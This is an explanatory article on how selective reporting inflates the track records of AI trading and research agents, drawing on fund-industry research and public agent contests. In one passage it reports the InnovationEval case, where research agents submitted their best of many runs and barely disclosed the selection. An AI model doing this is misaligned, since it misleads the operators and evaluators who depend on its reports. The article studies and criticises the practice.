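# Survivorship and selection bias in the reported track records of autonomous AI agents

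## How selection makes a record look better than the agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no human approval of each one. Agents trade shares and cryptocurrencies, write and repair software, and run scientific experiments. Their builders and sellers usually cite an agent's past results, or track record, as evidence of how well it works. These results might be the return on a trading account, a list of fixed bugs, or a research finding.

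The publisher of a track record normally also decides what goes into it. If they favor good results, the record overstates the agent's performance, an error statisticians call selection bias. A record can mislead even when every number in it is correct, because the reader cannot see what the publisher left out.

Suppose a developer builds a trading agent. A configuration is one fixed combination of model, prompt, tools, memory and settings. A run is one execution of the agent on a task or over a trading period, even if it crashes or she stops it partway. A trial is any result she could have picked as the headline, whether or not she published it. There can easily be more trials than runs. A single year of trading contains several trials if she can choose which quarter to show, and one run of a research agent may contain hundreds of experiments. A trial log is a dated record of every trial,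 including failures, that she keeps as the work happens.

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have done on past data. It suffers from look-ahead if it uses information that was not available at the simulated date, including any such information the model remembers from its training. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what government bills pay) divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, a measure of risk. People usually quote it per year. An agent that beats the risk-free rate by 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Alpha is the part of a return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to known investment styles would have earned.

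### A hundred agents without skill

Suppose 100 agents with no skill trade for a year. Their returns above the risk-free rate are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10%. The average return will be close to zero, but the best agent's will be about +25%, because the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average about 2.5. Its Sharpe ratio for the year will also be about 2.5. The agent's account statement is genuine, but its expected return above the risk-free rate for the following year is still zero.

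The multiplier depends only on the number of independent draws:

| Skill-less agents | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected best return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | about +15% |
| 100 | 2.51 | about +25% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | about +32% |

The first few hidden trials inflate a record the most. Publishing the best of ten trials and hiding the other nine adds 15 points, while going from 100 trials to 1,000 adds only seven. The spread of the results matters just as much. Averaging over four years instead of one cuts the standard deviation of each agent's annual return from 10% to 5%, so the best of 100 agents shows about +12.5% a year instead of +25%.

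Real agents presumably do differ in skill, but this softens the conclusion only a little. If the agents' true expected returns vary with a standard deviation of 3%, and luck still adds a standard deviation of 10%, the best of 100 will show a return of about +26%. On average, only about two of those 26 points come from skill, because luck accounts for about 92% of the variance. Picking the top agent is still a sensible way to choose one, but its past return is a bad forecast of its next return.

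### Where the choice enters

The test dates are the easiest part of an evaluation to choose. TradingAgents, a system of seven cooperating agents, had reported Sharpe ratios between 5.60 and 8.21 on three large technology stocks. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the test covered only January to March 2024, when those stocks were rallying. They also describe FinMem, a single trading agent whose reported gain of 23% on Microsoft shares became a loss of 22% over a slightly different and equally defensible period. The second test also included transaction costs, so the change of dates does not explain the entire reversal.

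The reporter has even more choice over settings. Nguyen and Pham list the number of agents, the rounds of debate between them, memory depth, temperature (how random the model's output is), prompt templates and the evaluation window. If each of these six settings has just three options, there are 729 combinations to try, and the published system is one of them.

Someone reporting results can also run the same configuration repeatedly and leave out the bad runs. Sometimes the agent does this itself. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a case study called InnovationEval, in which research agents did many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow.

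Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises because failed agents, funds or stocks have dropped out of the data. Suppose a website ranks 100 trading agents with no skill and removes any agent whose owner switches it off. If owners switch off every agent that lost money in its first year, about half remain, and their first-year returns average +8% because the losing agents are no longer counted.

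Selection is harder to detect when the records start in private. Suppose an operator opens ten small accounts, tells nobody, waits a year, and then announces the best one with its history. Even if none of the agents has any skill, that history will show a return of about +15%. An auditor examining the account would find an unbroken series of real trades from the first day, and would have no reason to suspect that the other nine existed.

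Publication bias affects whole literatures because researchers and journals are more likely to publish good or striking results. Nguyen and Pham's survey includes trading figures for eight systems, all of which reportedly made gains. In StockBench, a benchmark that used prices from March to July 2025, most agents failed to beat buying and holding the shares. Look-ahead in the older tests could explain part of that contrast, so the contrast does not measure publication bias. Still, the eight published results are little evidence of how unpublished systems performed.

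Selection can also bias a result without anyone choosing a flattering number. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes an agent that repairs faults in large computer systems and can look up its past cases. An analysis of a month of its work had credited the lookups with a 19% improvement. But the agent could find a relevant case only if it had already solved a similar fault, so the analysis compared familiar faults with new ones. The remedy was a control arm that faced the same mix of faults with lookups disabled.

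### How finance measured the effect

Economists found these problems in the records of investment funds decades before AI agents existed. Fund companies often merge a poorly performing mutual fund into a better one, and the poor record then disappears from lists of current funds. A patient researcher can still recover it from old directories and filings.

*Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) measured survivorship bias by following every fund in its sample from the end of 1976, using merger terms to work out what investors in vanished funds had received. The sample held 188 US stock funds with at least $15 million each, of which 42 had merged away by the end of 1993, according to *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001). The surviving funds had an average alpha of −0.13% a year, and the vanished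 ones −2.88%. The 1996 study put the survivorship bias at 0.906 percentage points a year.

The bias in an average equals the share of members that vanished times the performance gap between the survivors and the vanished. The 2001 paper covered 342 funds, including small ones, and 125 of them had disappeared. If small funds had the same alphas as large ones, the performance gap is 2.75 points a year and the bias is 125/342 × 2.75, or about one point a year.

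The same paper shows that listing every fund does not remove survivorship bias if returns are missing. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) at the University of Chicago sold a database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. The database listed the dead funds but had no monthly returns for 51 of the 154 small funds, and all but one of those 51 had merged or closed. Elton and colleagues estimated that the gaps raised average alpha by about 0.36 points a year. A trial log that names every failed run but omits the scores would have the same defect.

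In mutual fund data, survivorship bias grew with the length of the sample. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 1,346 were still operating at the end. Funds that disappeared had done about 4% a year worse than those that lasted. The researchers built every possible survivor-only sample from those years and compared each with the full data. The bias averaged 0.07% a year in one-year samples, 0.37% in five-year samples, 0.66% in ten-year samples, and about 1% in samples longer than 15 years.

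They attribute this to companies closing funds after several bad years rather than one. The latest returns in a sample have therefore been through fewer rounds of closure than older ones, and they make up most of a short sample. In *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, the investment firm Dimensional reports a similar magnitude in more recent data. Leaving out dead funds overstated the median alpha by 0.60% a year between 1991 and 2020.

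Survivorship can also make luck look repeatable. Brown and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* how this follows from differences in volatility. Suppose two groups of agents have an expected return of zero, with a standard deviation of 5% in the first group and 20% in the second. If owners close any agent that loses more than 10% in a year, the survivors will average about +0.3% in the first group and about +10% in the second. The same happens the next year, so among agents that last both years, the first year's return appears to predict the second year's.

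This effect is real, but an opposite one can outweigh it. When owners judge agents over several years, they mostly remove those that lost twice, so the survivors include many that did well in one period and badly in another. Carhart and colleagues found that excluding defunct funds from their US data made good performance look less persistent.

Hedge fund databases have another source of bias, because the funds are private and choose whether to report. A manager can run a fund without reporting, join a database after a period of good returns, and supply the earlier returns then. Researchers call this backfill. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in a draft of *The Fix is In*, cite an estimate by Malkiel and Saha that backfilled returns exceed later ones by an average of 7.3 percentage points a year. The bias in a complete record is that difference multiplied by the backfilled share of the record,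 so if a fifth of the record is backfilled, the bias is about 1.5 percentage points a year.

Researchers had usually dealt with backfill by deleting the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's history. Jorion and Schwarz found that 60% of funds had backfilled more than 12 months and 40% more than 24. Deleting a year cut the percentage of backfilled returns by only 18%, and deleting two years by 28%. The backfilled returns that remained probably created the apparent advantage of young and small funds. In the published version (2019), they recommend deleting all returns from before the fund joined the database. For an agent, the corresponding date is the day its operator first told the public which account to watch.

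In a practice called incubation, a fund company opens several funds with its own money, runs them out of public view, and later opens some to investors and shuts the rest. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk, and that the advantage vanished once the public could buy them. In *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, published by the Darden School of Business, Evans described the logic: "You take 10 funds, one is going to hit." The same piece reports that his study covered 1996 to 2005 and found that managers had incubated almost a quarter of new funds.

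For an earlier working paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (2009), Evans looked for failed incubated funds by searching regulatory filings for funds that had closed while the fund company was still a principal shareholder. He searched only companies that had also brought an incubated fund to market, so he would have missed any company whose every attempt failed. The funds that companies brought to market had returned over 13% a year more than the ones they closed, but the two groups did not differ significantly after adjusting for risk. Companies seem to have chosen funds by raw return, which often means choosing whichever fund held the kind of shares that happened to rise.

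Selection may not account for the whole incubation advantage. *Star Creation*, a law-review article, notes that some companies subsidise their incubated funds and stop once the public has bought in. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds that companies released had done badly in incubation, and linked these releases to investment categories that were attracting a lot of money.

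### Why agents make the problem worse

Research on language models in finance has adopted little of this. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias and two papers (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias. The reviewers use "survivorship bias" to mean that failed companies are missing from the test data, so the problem of missing agents has received even less attention.

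The fund figures are also a poor guide to the size of the bias in agents, and are probably too low. The 1% a year comes from diversified funds, 3.6% of which disappeared in an average year. Both factors in the calculation rise when results vary more and owners give up sooner.

The most obvious difference between incubating a fund and backtesting an agent is cost. An incubated fund needs seed money and often several years. Nguyen and Pham estimate that a system of seven trading agents costs roughly $0.50 to $2.00 in model fees for each daily decision. At that rate, a three-month backtest of about 63 trading days costs between $32 and $126. Backtesting the 100 agents with no skill in the example would cost about $3,200 to $12,600, which a developer could pay from a modest research budget without risking investors' money.

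An operator who asks an agent for one run and publishes the run's best result may not know how many trials that result was selected from, because the agent ran them before reporting back. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of agents working on research tasks and counted 6,115 experiments on a single benchmark. On another, a contest to train a model quickly, rerunning one configuration changed the result by more than most changes of configuration did. The agents still treated many of these fluctuations as improvements, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a gain that was not real.

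Unlike a fund manager, who can trade through a given year only once, an agent can repeat the same task as often as its operator likes and give a different answer each time. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks research agents to rediscover known scientific findings, ran every task three times per agent and found substantial differences between the repeats. An operator can therefore get a better record by running the agent again, without improving it.

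Repeating a task and keeping the best output is fine if the reported score describes that procedure. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a few attempts are enough to pick a good piece of work once someone has checked that the agent followed the rules, but that ranking two configurations took tens of runs. The chosen work also lost part of its gain from the year used for tuning when it was scored on a later year of data.

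## State the claim and count every trial behind it

"My agent made 30% last month" is a claim about one account in one month, but readers tend to take it to mean that the agent usually makes money, beats other agents, or would make money for them. Hidden trials ruin the evidence for some of these claims but don't weaken it for others, so it helps to establish first which claim the reporter is making.

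### What each claim needs

One checked success is enough to establish a claim that says only that something happened. If an agent produces a valid proof, the number of failed attempts before it doesn't change that fact. The same is true of a profit on a brokerage statement, though a profit is less impressive than a proof because luck can produce one.

A claim about how often an agent succeeds has to count every run. Suppose an operator shows ten successes without reporting the total number of runs. If those were the only ten runs, the true success rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If there were also 90 failures, the best estimate is 10%.

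To show that an agent beats an alternative, the reporter has to give both the same tasks, the same period and the same number of attempts. The gap between them also has to be bigger than the gap between two copies of the same agent, which can be large. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), the gap between two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed was more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. In one of their tests, an agent lost $88 on one schedule and gained $21 on another 15 minutes apart.

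When a claim is about the most a system can do, the best result is the right evidence, as long as the reporter says how many attempts it took. Such a claim is useful when someone can recognise the good attempt before relying on it, as with a proof. Nobody can recognise the best trading run until the period is over, when it is too late to invest in it.

Buyers mostly care whether the agent will make money for the next user. Supporting that claim requires all the runs, a fair comparison, and some reason to expect the future to resemble the test. The reporter can make this easier by claiming less, provided the advertisement also makes only the smaller claim. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 studies, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a claim about a few assets fixed before the test needs different evidence from a claim about a whole market whose membership changes.

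### Twelve configurations or sixty runs

Xu and colleagues also give a small example of counting trials. A researcher tries four prompts with each of three memory settings, which makes 12 configurations, and runs each configuration five times, for 60 runs in total. She has chosen among 12 results if she publishes the configuration with the best average, but among 60 if she publishes the best single run.

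Suppose that no configuration has any skill and that the return from a single run has a standard deviation of 10%. Suppose also that half of the variance comes from how well a configuration happens to suit the period, which all five of its runs share, and half from randomness between runs. Averaging five runs divides only the second half by five, so the standard deviation of an average is √(50 + 10), or about 7.7%. The best of 12 draws is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the best average will be about +13%. The best single run will be about +22%.

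Even if each configuration were run a thousand times, the best average would still be about +11.5%, because the agent trades through the same market history in every run. Reruns measure how much an agent's results vary, but they do not correct for picking the configuration that suited the test.

Published studies often blur the difference between repeating a run and accounting for how its settings were chosen. The FinMem paper reports five repeated runs and a significance test for its trading agent, whose gain on Microsoft stock became a loss over different dates. But the paper chose the agent's risk setting because it earned the most during the test period, as Xu and colleagues note, and repeating the runs doesn't correct for that choice.

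In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) examined 75 papers with a trading test and found that 23 gave a trial count. Thirteen of these gave the number of repeated runs of a single configuration. Only ten gave the number of strategies or configurations the researchers had searched through, which is the number a reader needs. Another seven papers reported a result adjusted for the search. Zhang sells research tools in this area and used language models to classify the papers, but he fixed his categories in advance and released the quotation behind each classification.

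One sentence can disclose how many trials are behind a result. *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for trading research, ran nine models at every level of reasoning effort they supported, for a total of 38 configurations. It ran each configuration in two settings, one that let the model revise its strategy and one that did not. Anyone quoting the top score can say that it is the best of 38 results, or the best of 76 if it could have come from either setting.

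If the researcher with 60 runs could have reported the result for any one of five stocks, she had 300 single-stock results to choose from. Many of them would be correlated, so luck would inflate the best one less than the best of 300 independent trials. The log should still list all 300, and a statistical correction can account for the correlation later.

### Where trials hide

A reader can usually see the configurations that a study compares. Other trials take place before the study starts, or somewhere the reader would not think to look:

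- Developers test agents before the public record begins. Nof1, a startup that runs trading contests between AI models, did several trial runs before its first contest, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.
- They revise prompts after seeing results. In Nof1's early runs, fees wiped out the agents' small gains, so the company changed the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger trades.
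- Owners close losing accounts, or announce only one of several.
- Organisers hold contest after contest, each with a new winner. Recall Labs alone has run about 20 trading arenas, according to an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.
- Analysts check the results repeatedly as data arrives. Barton and colleagues watched one p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong) go from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Stopping at the first or last of these would have produced a "significant" finding.

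Xu and colleagues want the log to include failed candidates, revisions made after someone looked at the returns, and decisions to stop. They add that a log cannot recover searches run before logging began.

### Alpha Arena: one contest, many headlines

A public record can still leave a lot of choice about which results to report, as Nof1's contest, Alpha Arena, shows. In Season 1, six models each traded $10,000 in cryptocurrency futures for 17 days from 18 October 2025, using the same prompt and data. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports gains of $2,232 for Qwen and $489 for DeepSeek, and losses of $3,081 for Claude, $4,531 for Grok, $5,671 for Gemini and $6,267 for GPT-5. The average return was −28% and the median was −38%.

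Reports of the losers' results conflict, even though the contest was public. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists balances that Nof1's founder had shared. The balances agree with Protos on the two winners but differ on the other four models, and they put Gemini ahead of Grok.

The choice of date changed the reported returns far more. On 28 October, Blockchain.News' *DeepSeek Tops Alpha Arena* (2025) reported a 130% return for DeepSeek in ten days. Three days later, Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* listed DeepSeek at +48% and Qwen at +31%. By the close on 3 November, DeepSeek's gain was under 5% and Qwen had overtaken it.

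Nof1 had warned during the season that "early successes may be the result of luck", and said it did not intend to declare a permanent best model from a single run. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) tested the luck explanation by simulating random trades in the same coins with similar leverage. Random trading matched the best model's mid-season profit about 10% of the time. But that model was the best of six, and if six traders each have an independent 10% chance of making that profit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the models traded the same coins and their results were not fully independent.

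Season 1.5 ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025 and used contracts that tracked US technology stocks. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four modes. New Baseline was the standard setup, Monk Mode pushed the models to protect their capital, Situational Awareness showed them their rivals' standings, and Max Leverage made them borrow heavily. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg story that ThinkAdvisor (2026) republished.

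The winner was an unreleased version of Grok that had entered as a "mystery model". Çelebi (2025), in *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*, reported on 8 December that the model would soon launch, after it had outperformed its competitors. An anonymous entry works much like an incubated fund, since the owner can wait for the result before attaching a name to it. There is no sign that xAI, the company behind Grok, had other, undisclosed entries, but a reader of the later headlines could not have ruled that out.

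Those headlines varied a lot. The site Aigazine advertised a 34.59% return from the Situational Awareness account alone, and gave higher and lower numbers in other articles. Dudov, writing for the same site, gave yet another figure as the final balance. *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading Contest* (Gairola, 2026) relied on a post from the X Freeze account that Musk had shared.

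| Figure for Grok 4.20 | Return on $10,000 | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,968 | +69.7% | Best account, during the contest | Aigazine |
| $14,673 | +46.7% | Situational Awareness, "final equity" | Dudov |
| $13,459 | +34.6% | Situational Awareness | Aigazine |
| 12.11% | +12.1% | All four modes, at the 3 December close | Aigazine |
| About $11,060 | +10.6% | All four modes, as reported in January | Gairola |

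The 12.11% figure is the fairest summary of Grok's performance because it includes all four accounts and stops on the official closing date. The accounts had equal stakes, so if the best one made 34.59%, the other three must have averaged less than 5%.

The best account's return is roughly what luck would produce. The six returns in Season 1 had a standard deviation of about 34.5 percentage points. If 32 accounts lose a third of their money on average and have the same spread, the best of them should still make about 38%. Cryptocurrencies are more volatile than technology stocks, so the Season 1 spread may be too wide for Season 1.5, but leverage produced very large swings in that season too.

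Grok's consistency is better evidence than its best return. Aigazine reported that it was profitable in all four modes. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 accounts, the chance of at least one model being profitable in all four modes would be about 1 in 300. But Grok's four accounts traded the same stocks in the same two weeks, so a single lucky habit could have helped them all. That habit may have been trading less. In Situational Awareness mode, Grok made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418, and overtrading had already been expensive in Season 1.

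Gairola's article also described Grok as reportedly the only model to finish in profit. That can only be true of averages over the modes. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a high-school science project by Lu and Wang, found that DeepSeek gained about 7% in Monk Mode and lost about half its money in New Baseline. It also describes a test phase before the official season and continued trading until 12 December. Each of the 32 accounts could be reported as of the end of any of these three phases, which gives 96 possible headline results.

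Other contests follow the same pattern. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and ThinkAdvisor reports that every one had at least one model that made money, while the median model was profitable in only two. Models with little skill could produce a similar tally. If a contest has eight models, each with an independent 30% chance of a profit, the chance that at least one is profitable is 94%, and the chance that at least half are is 19%. Over 11 contests, that comes to about ten with a profitable model to advertise and about two in which at least half the models made money.

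Selection might also hide successful agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that the results of publicised trading bots have so far been indistinguishable from chance. He expects people with a working agent to earn more by keeping quiet. Public contests may therefore be a poor guide to what private firms can do, but silence from hedge funds is no evidence that an agent sold on its public record works.

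### Records that keep everyone in the count

Two fleets of agents built by the laboratory DX Research Group are examples of a full count. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and agents running the same model traded 12 highly speculative coins for 21 days in February and March 2026. Barton and colleagues, who work for the laboratory, report that 16.2% of the accounts were profitable and that the median account ended with 49.2% of its stake.

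More than 550 owners could each have truthfully reported a profit, even though the typical owner lost half their money. The game charged 2.3% on every swap and regularly eliminated the weakest coin, so the losses do not show that the model trades badly in general.

Even when every trial is counted, the choice of summary affects how the results look. Users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, which makes the experiment sound nearly harmless. Presumably some large accounts raised that total by doing well or sitting out much of the trading. Someone deciding whether to open an account would want both the total and the median, which shows how a typical user did.

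The second fleet traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Barton and colleagues compared it with ordinary traders on the same exchange over matching periods. Over four days, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, while the human traders made money on 50%. Over a week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts.

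The human sample in this comparison came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favor people who are doing well. The simulation overstated the agents' results because it ignored some trading costs and was slow to close positions that a real exchange would have closed. The test also covered only a few days of trading. Still, the fleet had lost $217,000 by late July at a common fee rate and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees alone do not explain its losses.

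A full count needs a rule for which agents to include. Depending on the rule, the total number of agents ever in the second fleet ranged from 336 to 599. An operator may have a good reason to leave out agents that never traded, for example, but should choose the rule before looking at the returns.

Someone can also count every agent and then pick a flattering group. The researchers divided the second fleet by eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine cohorts, and found no group with a reliably positive return. They had earlier claimed twice to have found the only profitable group, and had to retract both claims. With 23 independent groups of unskilled agents, the chance that at least one group's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero is about 44%.

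### Do the winners win again?

If contests measure skill, the same models should tend to do well in different contests. For comparison, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, describes a test in which ten models traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks from April 2026, each starting with $100,000. Qwen did best, gaining 9.9%, and DeepSeek did worst, losing 15.1%.

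The table lists those results alongside those of the two Alpha Arena seasons. The Season 1.5 column uses balances that Aigazine published shortly after the official close, which appear to be averages over the four modes.

| Model family | Season 1, cryptocurrency | Season 1.5, US technology stocks | Hong Kong, mainly currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +22.3%, first of six | −40.5% | +9.9%, first of ten |
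| DeepSeek | +4.9%, second | −40.6% | −15.1%, last |
| GPT | −62.7%, last | −10.9% | Near zero |

If the winner of each contest were random, there would be about a 30% chance of some model family winning at least two of the three, so Qwen's two wins are weak evidence of skill. They look more convincing if the middle column is left out. DeepSeek went from second place to last, and GPT, which came last in Season 1, lost far less in Season 1.5 than either of the early winners.

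These comparisons are rough because the contests used different model versions and markets. A change in ranking could come from either difference, or from luck. The Hong Kong team calls its six weeks "a snapshot". In the team's press release, Qwen is the most profitable model in one place and Kimi has the strongest return in another.

Comparisons within one system are cleaner. Nof1 saw the rankings change from run to run in its own tests. In the second DX fleet, Barton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.018 between agents' rankings in one period and the next, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A user who picked the agents that had just done best would have done about as well by picking at random.

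## Check the dates, the assets, the costs and what the model already knew

A trading record can be misleading even if it counts every trial. If the test period happened to suit the chosen stocks, or the model's training data showed how the period ended, every run in the log will look better than it should. Readers can check the dates and assets from the published report alone, but they need the agent's trades and daily returns to check costs and market exposure. Finding out what the model had already learned about the period usually requires a new test.

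### Dates

Published tests of trading agents tend to be short. FinMem's covered five stocks over six months, twice as long as the test behind TradingAgents' record, according to Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* They built FINSABER, a backtesting system with data from 2004 to 2024, and used it to rerun FinMem and FinAgent, another trading agent with published code.

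The first reruns used dates from the FinMem paper, October 2022 to April 2023. The paper had reported a gain of 23.3% on Microsoft shares. In the reruns, after an ordinary broker's commission, FinMem gained 12.8% with GPT-4o and lost 7.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Someone who just held the shares would have gained 21.2%.

FinMem's 22% loss on the same shares comes from a second test, which ran two months longer, to June 2023. The extra months cannot explain the loss by themselves, although Li, Kim and colleagues present it as an effect of the extension. Microsoft's shares rose in those two months. An account that was up 23.3% in April and down 22.0% in June would also have lost 37% in between, but the largest fall in the second test was 29.4%. The agent must already have been doing worse during the months that both tests cover.

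Trading costs probably do not explain the reversal either. Nguyen and Pham say the second test included them, but its figure comes from the paper on FinCon, a rival agent, and Xu and colleagues found no mention of trading costs in that paper. FinCon's developers ran FinMem as a comparison for their own agent, which made 31.6% on the same stock, and they may have used a different model or settings from the first test. The reversal is therefore good evidence that FinMem's results are fragile, but it does not show how much of the change came from the dates.

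FINSABER's longer tests do that better. On four famous stocks (Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft) over two decades, the agents clearly out-earned a buy-and-hold investor only on Tesla. The main test chooses stocks by a fixed rule rather than by fame. At the start of each year, it applies the rule to the companies then in the S&P 500 index, including those that later left the stock exchange. Each agent trades each stock separately, and the researchers average the results. The table gives the average annual return for two of the rules, with the average Sharpe ratio in brackets.

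| Rule for picking stocks | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 6.7% (0.32) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Largest recent price rises | 9.9% (0.38) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

FinAgent's 14.0% is the only result that favours an agent. Its Sharpe ratio was much lower than that of buying and holding, so a few very good stock-years probably lifted the average. Li, Kim and colleagues estimate FinAgent's alpha at 6.6% a year, but the p-value is 0.35, so luck could easily have produced it.

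Results also depended on how the market moved that year, so a record from a single good year is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a bad one. In years when the S&P 500 rose by 20% or more, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent. In years when the index fell by 20% or more, the averages were −0.28 for buying and holding, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem.

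The study covers only two agents, and both trade one stock at a time, so it does not show how well an agent could manage a whole portfolio. GPT-4o's training data probably covered many of the years in the test, but that should have helped the agents.

### Assets

Tesla, Netflix and Amazon are famous partly because their shares rose so much. A researcher who picks them today for a backtest that starts in 2010 is using information that nobody had in 2010, even if the agent sees only old prices.

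In FINSABER's results, buying and holding, which takes no skill, earned an average of 22.2% a year on the four famous stocks and 6.7% on stocks picked at random from the index. The comparison is rough, since the tests used different holding periods and Tesla's shares have a shorter history, but most of the gap of about 15 points a year must come from the choice of stocks. An agent that just held the four famous stocks a researcher gave it would look very skilled.

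The bias should shrink as the test period gets closer to the date the list was drawn up. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* introduces rta-bench-1, a benchmark in which agents trade shares in 56 of today's largest US companies in three different years. The table compares equal holdings of all 56 with an S&P 500 index fund.

| Test period | All 56 stocks | S&P 500 fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
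| 2020 | +40.1% | +17.2% | +22.9 points |
| 2022 | −12.4% | −18.6% | +6.2 points |
| 2026, to November | +11.4% | +12.1% | −0.7 points |

Part of the difference comes from holding equal amounts of each stock, while the fund puts more money into bigger companies. But an agent that made 30% on this list in 2020 would have easily beaten the index and still done worse than someone who bought everything on the list.

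The same bias also shows in the agents' trades. Nearly every stock on the list beat the S&P 500 fund, whether the agents bought or sold it. Over the 20 trading days after a decision, the stocks they bought beat the fund by 1.01% on average and the stocks they sold beat it by 0.94%, so the gain on the stocks they bought is little evidence of skill.

A neutral-sounding selection rule can also introduce hindsight. Xu and colleagues note that the paper on CryptoTrade, a cryptocurrency agent, justified its choice of coins with market values from June 2024, although its main tests took place in 2023. FinCon's developers considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. A company that failed or received little news coverage during the test period would have been less likely to qualify.

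The best remedy is a list of stocks fixed before the test began, or a record of which companies were in the index on each date, including those that later disappeared. If neither exists, the reader can at least compare the agent's return with that of an equal-weighted portfolio of the same stocks. The stocks are still chosen with hindsight, but the agent gets no credit for that in the comparison.

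### Costs

Every trade costs money. The broker may charge commission, the buying price is a little above the selling price, and a large order moves the price against the trader. The annual cost is roughly the amount traded in a year multiplied by the cost per dollar traded. An agent that replaces its whole portfolio every week sells and buys everything 52 times a year, so it trades 104 times the portfolio's value. If trading costs 0.05% of the amount traded, the agent pays about 5.2% of the portfolio's value a year.

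Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents by Ye and others in *The Alpha Illusion* (2026). It covered five stocks over a year and found a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. If the portfolio's volatility was 20% a year, the 0.21 drop implies costs of about 4% a year. Xu and colleagues add that readers cannot rebuild the portfolio's Sharpe ratio or account for every cost from the published results, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

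The original TradingAgents paper reported Sharpe ratios of at least 5.60. Nearly all of the drop to 0.22 therefore appeared before costs were subtracted, in a test that used different stocks and a longer period.

Small trading costs can wipe out the profit from a real signal. In the research behind rta-bench-1, the model GPT-5.6 Luna scored the tone of each headline, and its scores had a weak but statistically significant link to the next day's returns. A trader following the scores would have had to replace 82% of the top-ranked stocks every day. A cost of 2.7 basis points for each purchase and each sale would have erased the gap in returns between the best- and worst-ranked stocks. On the top group alone, that cost comes to 0.82 × 2 × 2.7 × 252, or about 1,100 basis points (11%) a year.

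The calculation should also include the model's fees, which matter most for small accounts. Nguyen and Pham estimate that each daily decision costs $0.50 to $2.00, which comes to $126 to $504 a year for a system like TradingAgents. That is 1.3% to 5% of a $10,000 account, but at most 0.05% of a $1 million account.

### Market exposure and chance

An investor who keeps half her money in an index fund and half in government bills will lose about half as much as the market in a bad year. Compared with the index, she will look clever that year, although she has made no decisions. In a good year, the same portfolio will trail the index.

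Factor regression separates this kind of result from skill. The analyst takes the agent's daily return above the risk-free rate and fits the equation

return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

where the factors are the daily returns of the market, of small companies relative to large ones, of growth stocks relative to the market, and of recent winners relative to recent losers. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ measure how much of each the agent held. The investor with half her money in the index has b₁ = 0.5 and an alpha of zero in every year, good or bad.

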